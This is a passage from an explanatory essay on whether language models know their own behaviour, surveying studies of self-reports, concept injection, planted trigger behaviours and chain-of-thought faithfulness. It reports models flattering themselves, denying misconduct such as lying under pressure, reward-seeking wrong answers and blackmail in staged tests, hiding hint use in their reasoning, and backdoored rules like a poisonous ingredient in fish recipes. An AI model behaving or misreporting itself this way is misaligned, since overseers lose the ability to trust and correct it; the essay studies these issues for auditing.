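| Choosing an answer it thinks is wrong to earn more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
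| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Passing the customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die in a staged scenario | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| **Average** | **0.04** | **0.24** | **0.28** | **0.35** |

Direct self-reports were almost useless. The descriptions might have been too vague, so the models also saw the exact questions or scenarios from the tests, which raised the average correlation to 0.24.

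This may not be evidence of self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the same items and asked what capable AI agents *in general* would do, the answers predicted each model's own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The difference could easily be chance, and the data are consistent with an advantage of at most about 0.03 from asking a model about itself.

The average of several other models' answers about themselves correlated even more strongly with a model's behaviour, at 0.35. This comparison is slightly unfair because averaging cancels out individual errors. A fairer comparison pairs one model's answers with one model's behaviour at a time. Measured this way, a model's answers correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

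Models made no better use of their own records than an outside analyst did. When researchers showed a model its measured rates in some conditions and asked it to predict the rest, it scored 0.19 on average. Claude Sonnet 4, the outside analyst, scored 0.28 with the same records. In a smaller test, each of six models predicted how well all six, identified by name, would do in different exam subjects. The other five all predicted Llama 3.3 70B's performance better than it did.

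### Whether there was anything to know

If all models behaved alike, none of them would have anything special to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of a model's behaviour was its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the model-specific share is about 56%. The researchers estimated this share at 4% for exam accuracy and about 97% for breaking the airline's rules.

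The result for exam accuracy is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. The airline test leaves far more room for self-knowledge, but it covers only seven conditions, and the models were shown only the start of a potentially long conversation. The test of whether models favour some groups is probably the fairest, because it has 33 conditions, about three-quarters of the variation is model-specific, and the models were shown everything that defined each condition. In that test, asking a model about itself and asking it about AI agents in general both gave 0.26.

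The answers based on exact items contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not. After the researchers removed what that behaviour could predict, a correlation of 0.12 remained. This might reflect a little self-knowledge, or it might come from features of the items that would help anyone predict the model's behaviour.

Larger models' direct self-reports were not clearly more accurate than those of smaller models. They scored only 0.02 higher on the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true improvement could be as large as 0.17.

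### Answers that flatter the model

Models consistently rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models given a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they were given the exact items. They also rated themselves higher on exam accuracy, where a high rate is good.

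One reason seems to be that models treated "would you?" as a question about policy. Among the six smaller models, 72% of direct answers were exactly zero. The figure fell to 49% when the researchers asked the same question about AI agents in general. Similarly, when Malinowski asked islanders what they would do, they told him what they should do.

Describing the misbehaviour more explicitly sometimes made the denial stronger. When the question described the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer to earn points, one Gemini model's average estimate for itself fell from 75% to zero.

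The models might know how often they misbehave and hide it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique for embarrassing questions. The respondent says only how many of the behaviours on a list it would engage in, and the researchers compare the answers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour. The estimates had no correlation with behaviour. When asked in slang that treated misbehaviour as normal, one model gave informative answers about the forbidden tools, but the others did not. These results point to ignorance more than insincerity, though the researchers do not think they can fully separate the two.

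When models are asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves, their estimates are less flattering but no more accurate. Across all nine tests, models working from descriptions put their own rates 19 points too low on average, compared with 7 points too low for AI agents in general. The average size of the error was slightly larger for the general question, at 27 points compared with 25, but those errors ran in both directions and partly cancelled out. For example, models' estimates of how often they would choose a wrong answer to earn points were 2 points too low on average, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

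### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves. They measured how each model answered many yes-or-no questions about its behaviour and fine-tuned it to state its own rates. They then tested whether each model could predict how much more readily it endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no", a difference that varies a lot between models. All four became better at predicting this for new categories of question.

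The training also changed how the models answered the questions. The same weights produce a model's behaviour and its statements about that behaviour, so an adjustment that corrects the statements can shift the behaviour. The model may then have an accurate description of what it was like before the training. If G(M) is the model that results from training on M's record, the researchers need a case in which

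behaviour of G(M) = behaviour of M

and one round of training does not guarantee this.

Gemma 4 31B barely changed, and its predictions matched its behaviour before and after training about equally well (*r* ≈ 0.95). Llama 3.3 70B changed much more, and the researchers concluded that its predictions partly described its behaviour before training. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed least of all, but its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only about 0.7, so a stable model does not necessarily predict its own behaviour accurately.

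Some of the apparent gains on the other tests had nothing to do with self-knowledge. After training, the correlation between Llama's direct self-reports about favouring some groups and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, by 0.13, because the training had made Llama more typical.

The researchers then repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used and tested whether it helped with broader tendencies.

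| Model | Accuracy in predicting a feature of one answer | *r* for direct self-reports of tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting their next answer to a particular prompt, as in the earlier study, but improved little or not at all at predicting how often they would behave in a certain way across many prompts. Success at the kind of question Binder's team asked is therefore poor evidence that a model can describe its general tendencies.

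### A personality questionnaire for models

A model might know that it is more cautious or more long-winded than other models even if it doesn't know in which subjects it gives in to users most. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether models know how they compare with other models in this way. Earlier studies had given models questionnaires designed for people, so the models' answers might have failed to match their behaviour because human personality traits don't describe models well.

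Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits. The models also responded to 20 ordinary requests, five times each. Three other language models rated all of these responses for the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings (*r*) | Self-report and AI judges (*r*) | Human ratings and AI judges (*r*) |
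|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, confident, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.13** | **0.51** |

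People and AI judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' descriptions of themselves matched neither group's ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings, which is fairly high given that the ratings were noisy and even a perfect questionnaire could hardly have scored above 0.56. But with only 25 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also had little relation to the number of words a model wrote (*r* = 0.12).

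The result for responsiveness is a reason for caution about using one model to check another. The self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings, which on its own might suggest that models report their responsiveness accurately, but the human ratings give little support for that. Contreras treats the difference between the AI and human results as suggestive, since it comes from a single test that barely reached statistical significance.

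The models answered the questionnaire very consistently from one run to the next, but this did not make their answers accurate. Their consistency also depended on the format. When Contreras tested the same tendencies with short four-option scenarios, the models' rankings were almost unrelated to those from the direct items (*r* = −0.07).

Some of the mismatch could come from the rating scale. The scale doesn't define how often a model must refuse requests before it "tends to" refuse them, so different models may apply different thresholds. Quine had a similar worry about listeners comparing the loudness of sounds. Different thresholds would not explain why the models also fail to predict which situations lead them to misbehave, because that test compares each model only with itself.

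### Grammar the model uses and grammar it describes

Linguists rely heavily on speakers' judgments of sentences, which raises the question of whether a language model's judgments reflect the grammar it uses. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, could test this directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every sentence. They used pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", which differ in one small respect that makes one of them ungrammatical. The model's preference in use is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

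preference in use = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked 21 open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect, which sentence was better English or whether each one was acceptable. They measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other.

The models were mostly right about English both when researchers asked them directly and when researchers compared the probabilities they assigned, but the two methods often disagreed about particular pairs. After correcting for chance, agreement between the methods was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Larger models did better with the first method, and smaller ones did better with the second.

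Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a very similar model. Some of the models had the same design and training but different random starting weights. More similar models predicted each other better, but once the researchers accounted for similarity, a model had no advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for a piece of text, had the same result.

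Comparing only models that assign almost the same probabilities could not show whether they introspect, because a model that introspected perfectly would predict the other model's probabilities almost as well as its own. But introspection should still give a model an advantage over less similar related models in predicting its own probabilities, beyond what the differences between them explain. The researchers found no such advantage.

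The experiment assumes that probabilities are a good measure of what a model knows about grammar. Probability also depends on what a sentence means, since an ordinary sentence is more probable than a bizarre one even when both are grammatical. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that comparing the probabilities of two sentences is still valid if they express nearly the same message. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), simple programs that read a model's activations identified grammatical sentences better than its probabilities did, and the programs' scores were only moderately correlated with those probabilities. A model might therefore have a sense of grammar that its probabilities only partly reflect, and its answers could accurately report that sense even when they conflict with its probabilities.

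A model can describe English grammar very well but its own writing habits poorly. The probabilities it assigns to words determine what it writes, so they are still the right comparison for its statements about the rule it follows when writing.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Fine-tuning can also give a model a rule that it follows only after a rare cue. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-14B to have seven such hidden behaviours. One copy replied in French when the prompt contained a particular marker, and in English otherwise. Others put a poisonous ingredient only in fish recipes, or formatted a reply as computer output if the user made a personal aside.

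Such a model doesn't usually mention its hidden behaviour when someone asks about it. An earlier method attaches an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained on many other models with known planted behaviours to draw out self-reports. Across the seven behaviours, the rate at which it drew out a correct report ranged from 0% to 100%. Where it missed the behaviour, more than 95% of the answers described behaviour that the model did not have.

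For each model, Kutsyk and Zieliński identify a pattern in its activations that distinguishes its fine-tuning data from ordinary prompts. They then use those data to train an adapter that keeps the pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself. With these adapters, the models reported all seven behaviours at least some of the time and made about half as many false reports.

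The adapter learns by completing sentences in which the model has already admitted to something unusual, so an admission alone is weak evidence. The content of the admission is more informative, because the correct reports disappeared when the researchers substituted a random pattern of the same kind.

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data could also read the data directly. But fine-tuning on narrow data sometimes makes a model misbehave much more broadly, and the self-reports could predict this when it was not obvious from the data. These differ from ordinary self-reports because the researchers had to alter the model to get them. Still, they suggest that a model can contain information about a rule that it leaves out of its usual answers.

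### Narrow rules and broad tendencies

The models trained to choose condos as Macbeth were asked an easier question than the models that predicted their own misconduct. A weight for ceiling height affects every choice of condo in the same way, and their training included 50 choices that illustrated it. How often a model lies under pressure depends on the topic, the wording and the kind of pressure, and there may be nothing in the model that corresponds to the overall rate.

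Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a feature of a model's next answer is already present in the calculation that produces the answer, so fine-tuning only has to teach the model to report it. On their account, a rate across many situations is not present in any single calculation, so fine-tuning can make the model memorise the rate, but the knowledge won't extend to other behaviour.

An attribute weight is probably more like a feature of the next answer, because it is active whenever the model simulates a choice between condos. The rule about replying in French is also narrow and trained in, but it is presumably inactive when someone asks about it without including the trigger. If this is right, models should report best on rules that are active while they are answering. One test would be to ask Plunkett's models how often Macbeth would pick the larger condo in 100 typical pairs. If the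 hypothesis is correct, they should be better at stating his weights than at estimating that rate.

The difference between trained-in rules and native tendencies does not fully explain how accurately models describe themselves. Before any training in self-report, the same models described their native weights almost as accurately as their random ones, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.40. These native weights were still narrow preferences about particular kinds of purchase. Another model might also have guessed them, so the correlations show that the descriptions had some accuracy, but not that the knowledge was specific to the model.

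The strongest evidence for self-specific knowledge is still that Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted them after similar training. Song and colleagues object that the two models differ in many ways, and that a model more similar to Llama might have done as well. For a stricter test, researchers could train two copies of one model on different random weights for Macbeth and show each copy a record of the other's choices. They could then check whether either copy reports its own weights better than the other can infer them.

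A model can often be right about its native tendencies without any self-knowledge, because models resemble one another. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour at 0.53, better than any of its own statements did. A model with a good general theory of AI assistants will therefore describe itself fairly well, except where it differs from other assistants. If a quirk of training led one model to mark down loan applicants from a particular postcode, it might well say that it ignores postcodes, because it expects AI assistants to ignore them.

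## Checking a language model's statements against its internal workings

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller 2024 models, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model had computed the answer differently.

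The researchers traced the calculation through the network's *features*, which are patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6".

| Step | What the model described | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15. Write 5 and carry 1. | One path makes a rough estimate, which puts the total near 92. |
| 2 | Add the tens and the carried 1: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. | At the same time, another path finds the last digit: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. |
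| 3 | Put the 9 in front of the 5: 95. | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. |

The traced calculation never carries a 1. The researchers checked this by suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36. This disabled the last-digit path but left the rough estimate mostly intact, whereas in the schoolbook method the tens digit depends on the sum of the ones. The model then answered 98. Their account is incomplete, since it doesn't neatly explain why suppressing the final 9 produced 91. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes another unusual way of adding, in which Llama 3.1 8B uses circular representations of numbers.

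Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic. An outsider who knew nothing about the network would have given the same explanation as Claude, just as Nisbett and Wilson's observers often gave the same explanations as their subjects. "How did you get that?" can mean "How does one get that?", and Claude's explanation was a good answer to the second question, but it did not reveal the rule Claude had used.

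Researchers can rarely change a person's internal states, but they can change a model's and rerun the model on exactly the same text. So they can look for the shared states that Evans and Davies described, without having to wait for the speaker to learn or forget something. They can also test whether a report changes when the state it describes changes.

### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to demonstrate introspection.

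| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true. | Haiku says that it carried the 1. |
| Grounding | The state helps cause the description, so a different state would have produced a different description. | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because it learned to say so in training. |
| Internality | The state influences the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. | A model works out that it is obsessed with a topic from its own last few sentences. |
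| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it says so. | Researchers push a model towards the word "love". It begins "I am thinking about" and ends with the word that comes most easily. |

A loan officer who corrects her account of her rule after reading the auditor's table also fails the internality criterion, but this hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what rule she follows.

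The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Lindsey does not claim to have demonstrated it directly, and relies on questions that a model could not answer just by outputting whatever is active in the network.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested models by putting a known state into the network and asking about it, a method called *concept injection*. For the concept "bread", it works like this:

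1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remaining list of numbers, the *concept vector*, represents what is particular to bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its processing. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
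4. While the model reads the question and replies, add the vector to its activations at one *layer*, or stage of the network's calculation:

   new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

5. Compare the replies with those from control trials, in which the researchers inject nothing.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that had already written the concept, such as "bread", could have inferred the injection from its own text.

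The 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, which did best along with Opus 4, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. None of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials, though this is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A model's report of an injection was therefore quite informative in this experiment, but a denial was very weak evidence that no injection had occurred.

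To check whether the injected vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether the model was claiming to detect a thought just so that it could talk about the injected concept, such as bread. Inviting it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing made little difference to the detection rate, which was 18%.

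In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept had influenced its words even though it denied any influence, much as the shoppers denied that position had affected their choice. Even the successful reports contain claims that nobody has verified, such as that a thought felt artificial. The model also needed a lot of prompting. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

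Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people explained choices they had not made. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model normally called it an accident. But when the researchers also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that word, the model said it had intended the word. This result suggests that the model was checking its earlier internal state as well as the text. It also means that tampering with that state can make a model claim an intention it never had.

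### How a disturbance becomes a report

In *Latent Introspection* (February 2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed it before asking the model about it, so the model could not react to a continuing disturbance. The text was the same whether or not they had injected anything, so the model could not find clues in its own words either.

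Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, seemed not to detect the injections. Its probability of answering yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. But when the researchers translated the activations of earlier layers into word probabilities, they found a strong "yes" signal that faded in the last two or three layers. Giving the model a document that explained how it might access its earlier states raised the probability of yes to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

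The effects of wording make such reports harder to rely on. The same document worked better when the researchers wrongly told the model that they had retrained its weights. Average accuracy on trials with and without an injection was then 84%, compared with 70% for the correct description and 50% for guessing. The model apparently detected that something had happened without identifying what it was. For Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points.

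*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the model Gemma 3 27B answers when asked whether a concept has been injected into its internal activity. Some features promote "no" by default. When researchers inject a concept, other features respond to the disturbance and suppress that default. Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts of later layers, so a model can correctly report a change but misidentify the concept.

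The same study found that training strongly affects these reports. Before its developers trained it to act as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, began to tell the difference when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Other training seems to suppress true reports. When the researchers removed the activation pattern behind Gemma's refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

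*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) replaced the open-ended question with a test that needs no judge. The researchers give the model ten labelled words and either inject a concept at one of them or do nothing. The model must answer with the label of the affected word, or "none" if there was no injection. They tried six sets of labels, such as digits in order and letters in random order.

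| Model | Found the right word (chance is 10%) | Correctly answered "none" | Correctly answered "none", worst label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 50% |

All three models found the affected word far more often than chance, although the researchers had selected concepts that were relatively easy to locate. But with digits in random order, Llama reported a change in 87% of the trials that had none. Lindsey's finding of no false alarms therefore does not extend to every model and question.

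Zou and colleagues found two groups of *attention heads*, the parts of a network that carry information between positions in a text. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads influence which word it names. When the researchers gave the gate heads activations from an injection at one word and the router heads activations from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' word in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3–5%. When they reset the gate heads to their undisturbed state, the models mostly answered "none", even if the router heads still carried the location.

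The same paper summarises two criticisms of this research. Hahami and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions partly measure a general push towards answering "yes", a problem the ten-word test avoids. Shashwat Singh and colleagues argue that models may only be detecting that something is abnormal. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an abnormality in one's own processing can count as introspection under Lindsey's criteria. That seems fair as a point about definitions, but introspection in this sense is a more modest achievement than the word suggests.

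### Noticing a concept is not knowing a rule

Detecting an injected concept differs from reporting a decision rule. The concept is a single state that researchers have put into the network at unusual strength, whereas a rule connects features of many possible cases to decisions. A model could detect an injected thought about postcodes without detecting that postcodes affect its loan decisions. In a smaller example of this difference, Haiku's account of its sum mentioned the right digits but misdescribed what the model had done with them.

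*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, may help to explain this. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues measured how activations affect what a model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. They identified a set of representations that the model can report and reason with, while most of its processing is automatic and unavailable for either use. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place this set in a band of intermediate layers. Perhaps the numbers in a sum belong to the set and the procedure that combines them does not, but this is a guess about Haiku that the researchers did not test.

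### Do deciding and reporting share the same parts?

In the most relevant experiment on decision rules, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated Plunkett and colleagues' training on fictional shoppers using open models, whose internal workings they could examine. They tested whether a model's reports of the shoppers' weights depend on the states that drive its choices.

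They trained Qwen3-32B on choices by 100 characters and tested it at different stages, without ever training it to report its weights.

| Correlation (*r*) | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the model's choices and the characters' true weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Weights the model reported and the weights behind its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model had largely learned the rule, but its reports accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the weights it was using, compared with about 69% later. An auditor who checked only the quality of the model's decisions could therefore have received a nearly worthless explanation of them. Versions of the model with 14 billion parameters or fewer learned to decide well, but their reports never became accurate. Two of them tended to report the opposite of their preferences,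 and nobody has explained why.

To find out what had changed, the researchers removed parts of the training layer by layer. The later version depended on preference information stored five or six layers earlier in the network. They suspected that a preference must appear early enough for the machinery that puts things into words to use it. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, which forced it to store preferences early. Its reports became markedly more accurate. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between earlier and later versions, because the researchers themselves changed where the preferences were stored.

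They also asked whether deciding and reporting used the same parts of the network. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. One adapter in each pair sat on the earlier version of the model and reported inaccurately, and the other sat on the later version and reported accurately. Both made good decisions. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every part contributed to deciding and to reporting, which gave two lists of numbers, **d** and **r**. They compared the lists with a measure called cosine similarity:

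similarity = (d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + …) / (length of **d** × length of **r**)

The cosine similarity of two lists is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose an adapter has three parts, which contribute 3, 1 and 0 to deciding. If they contribute 3, 0 and 1 to reporting, the similarity between deciding and reporting is 9/10, or 0.9. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 3 to reporting, it is 0.1.

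The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Accurate reporters relied most on layer 38 for both reporting and deciding. Inaccurate reporters also relied most on layer 38 for reporting, but they relied most on layer 49 for deciding. The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect.

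This is good evidence that some of the accurate reports were grounded in the states behind the decisions. But the two groups' scores overlap, so they can't yet reliably show whether an individual model is confabulating, let alone lying. An accurate adapter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights through an unrelated process. The comparison also doesn't fully separate accuracy from training time, since the accurate adapters were all on the version with more training. The rules, with only five weights and a simple formula, were also much tidier than whatever leads a model to turn down a loan.

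### On the tip of whose tongue?

People sometimes can't think of a word but know they would recognise it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can be in a similar state and whether they report it. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21, yet picked the right word from four options. When the researchers told it the word began with u, it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 further attempts.

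This case was unusually clear, but the pattern was common. Across six models, giving a model the correct first letter of an English word it had repeatedly failed to name raised the success rate from 11% to 62%. Many of the failures were therefore on words the model could produce with a small hint.

In one study, fourteen models working through 1,503 English definitions could report that a word was on the tip of their tongue. Gemma 3 27B did so 4 times and Mistral 7B did so 1,468 times. The number of words a model could recognise but not name varied much less, from 132 to 521. How often a model made the report depended mainly on its model family. The odds of a report were about the same whether or not the model could recognise the word (odds ratio 1.06, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.50).

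The models' numerical confidence ratings were no better than chance at predicting whether they would name a word. Signals computed from the models, such as how much repeated answers varied and the activations before the answer, did better but still did not reliably distinguish recognisable words from the rest. How often the other five models failed on a word predicted a model's failure better than its own activations did, so those activations may mostly have reflected how hard the word was.

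### Written reasoning as a self-report

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers naturally take it as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. Unlike Haiku's explanation of its sum, this text is written before the answer, so it can help the model produce the answer, much as working on paper helps a person. Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer.

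Anthropic compared some of Claude's written reasoning with the computation behind it. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If the prompt suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from that answer, choosing steps that would lead to it.

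Other researchers test faithfulness by planting a hint in the question, without looking inside the model. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them. Chen's team tried six kinds of hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that when models used a hint, they disclosed it well under 20% of the time, and that training them to reach correct answers raised that rate only up to a point.

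Those results concern older models, but researchers still use the method. *CRoS* (2026), an October paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a careful version. The researchers take open-ended questions that a model answers correctly on its own, then add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. They calculate

disclosure rate = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

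If 40 answers switch and the reasoning attributes 10 of them to the hint, the rate is 25%. The hint almost certainly caused most of the switches, because the model answered correctly without the hint and was unlikely to pick the hinted wrong answer by chance.

Researchers can still easily get models to leave a hint out of their reasoning. For *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), researchers told models "I think the answer is [X] but I'm not sure". They looked for cases where this hint turned a wrong answer into a right one and the reasoning never mentioned it, and they discarded only three cases because the reasoning did mention it. However, no single disclosure rate describes a model, because disclosure varies with where and how the cue is delivered (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered*, 2026).

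A model's reasoning can be true even if it doesn't mention a hint. A correct hint might lead the model to consider an answer and then find a genuine argument for it. This explanation is much weaker when the hint is wrong and the model had previously answered correctly.

Hint tests also check only for influences that researchers have planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning that arises without a planted influence. For example, a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" and give an argument each time. In other cases, the reasoning contains nothing false but leaves out an important part of the decision.

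Written reasoning seems most trustworthy when the model needs it to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that reached this conclusion, and a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. By this standard, the written steps of a difficult calculation are better evidence than a paragraph explaining why an applicant was denied a loan, because a model can easily make the loan decision without writing anything.

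Looking inside the model is not yet a practical alternative for most users. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human work to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words, and captured only a fraction of the computation. *Would this change your answer?* reports that interpretability tools used on Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning switched on, did not improve the paper's evaluation of explanations.

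## How much a self-report should count as evidence

Most people who rely on a language model can't trace its circuits, so they have to decide how much its account of itself should change their minds. They can use Bayes' theorem for this, as the observer did to tell a rule about hats from a habit.

Suppose a bank wants a model to screen loan applications and worries that it secretly marks down people from one postcode. Audits of similar models suggest a 10% chance of this, so the bank asks the model. Suppose also that models with such a rule deny it 90% of the time, because most of them are unaware of it or have learned to give the respectable answer. Models without the rule deny it 98% of the time, and the other 2% wrongly confess. These figures are invented. Among 1,000 such models, the answers would be:

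| | Deny the rule | Admit the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Do not follow it | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Total | 972 | 28 | 1,000 |

If the model denies the rule, the chance that it follows the rule falls only from 10% to about 9.3%, because 90 of the 972 models that deny the rule follow it. If the model admits the rule, the chance rises to about 36%, because 10 of the 28 models that admit the rule follow it.

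The *likelihood ratio* measures a report's weight as evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(report if the system follows the rule) / P(report if it does not)

The ratio is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, for a denial, and 0.10/0.02, or 5, for an admission. A ratio of 1 would mean that the report is worthless as evidence, so a denial is nearly worthless. These models answer correctly 89% of the time, but a model that always said no would be right 90% of the time.

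An admission is stronger evidence because models without the rule rarely make one. If 5% of them made one instead of 2%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to 2, and an admission would raise the chance that a model has the rule to only 18%. A model that agrees with any criticism is therefore not much more informative than one that denies everything.

Now suppose the bank also submits pairs of applications that differ only in the address, and gets a result that is eight times more likely if the model follows the rule than if it doesn't. That result alone raises the chance that it does from 10% to about 47%. A denial from a separate conversation lowers this only to 45%, whereas an admission raises it to 82%.

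The real rates are hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) describes a "problem of calibration" that the philosopher Alvin Goldman raised about introspection. Researchers can identify a pain from a brain scan only because people reported pains during earlier scans, so they have no wholly independent way to check such reports. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel studied introspective reports together and still disagreed afterwards about how reliable the reports were.

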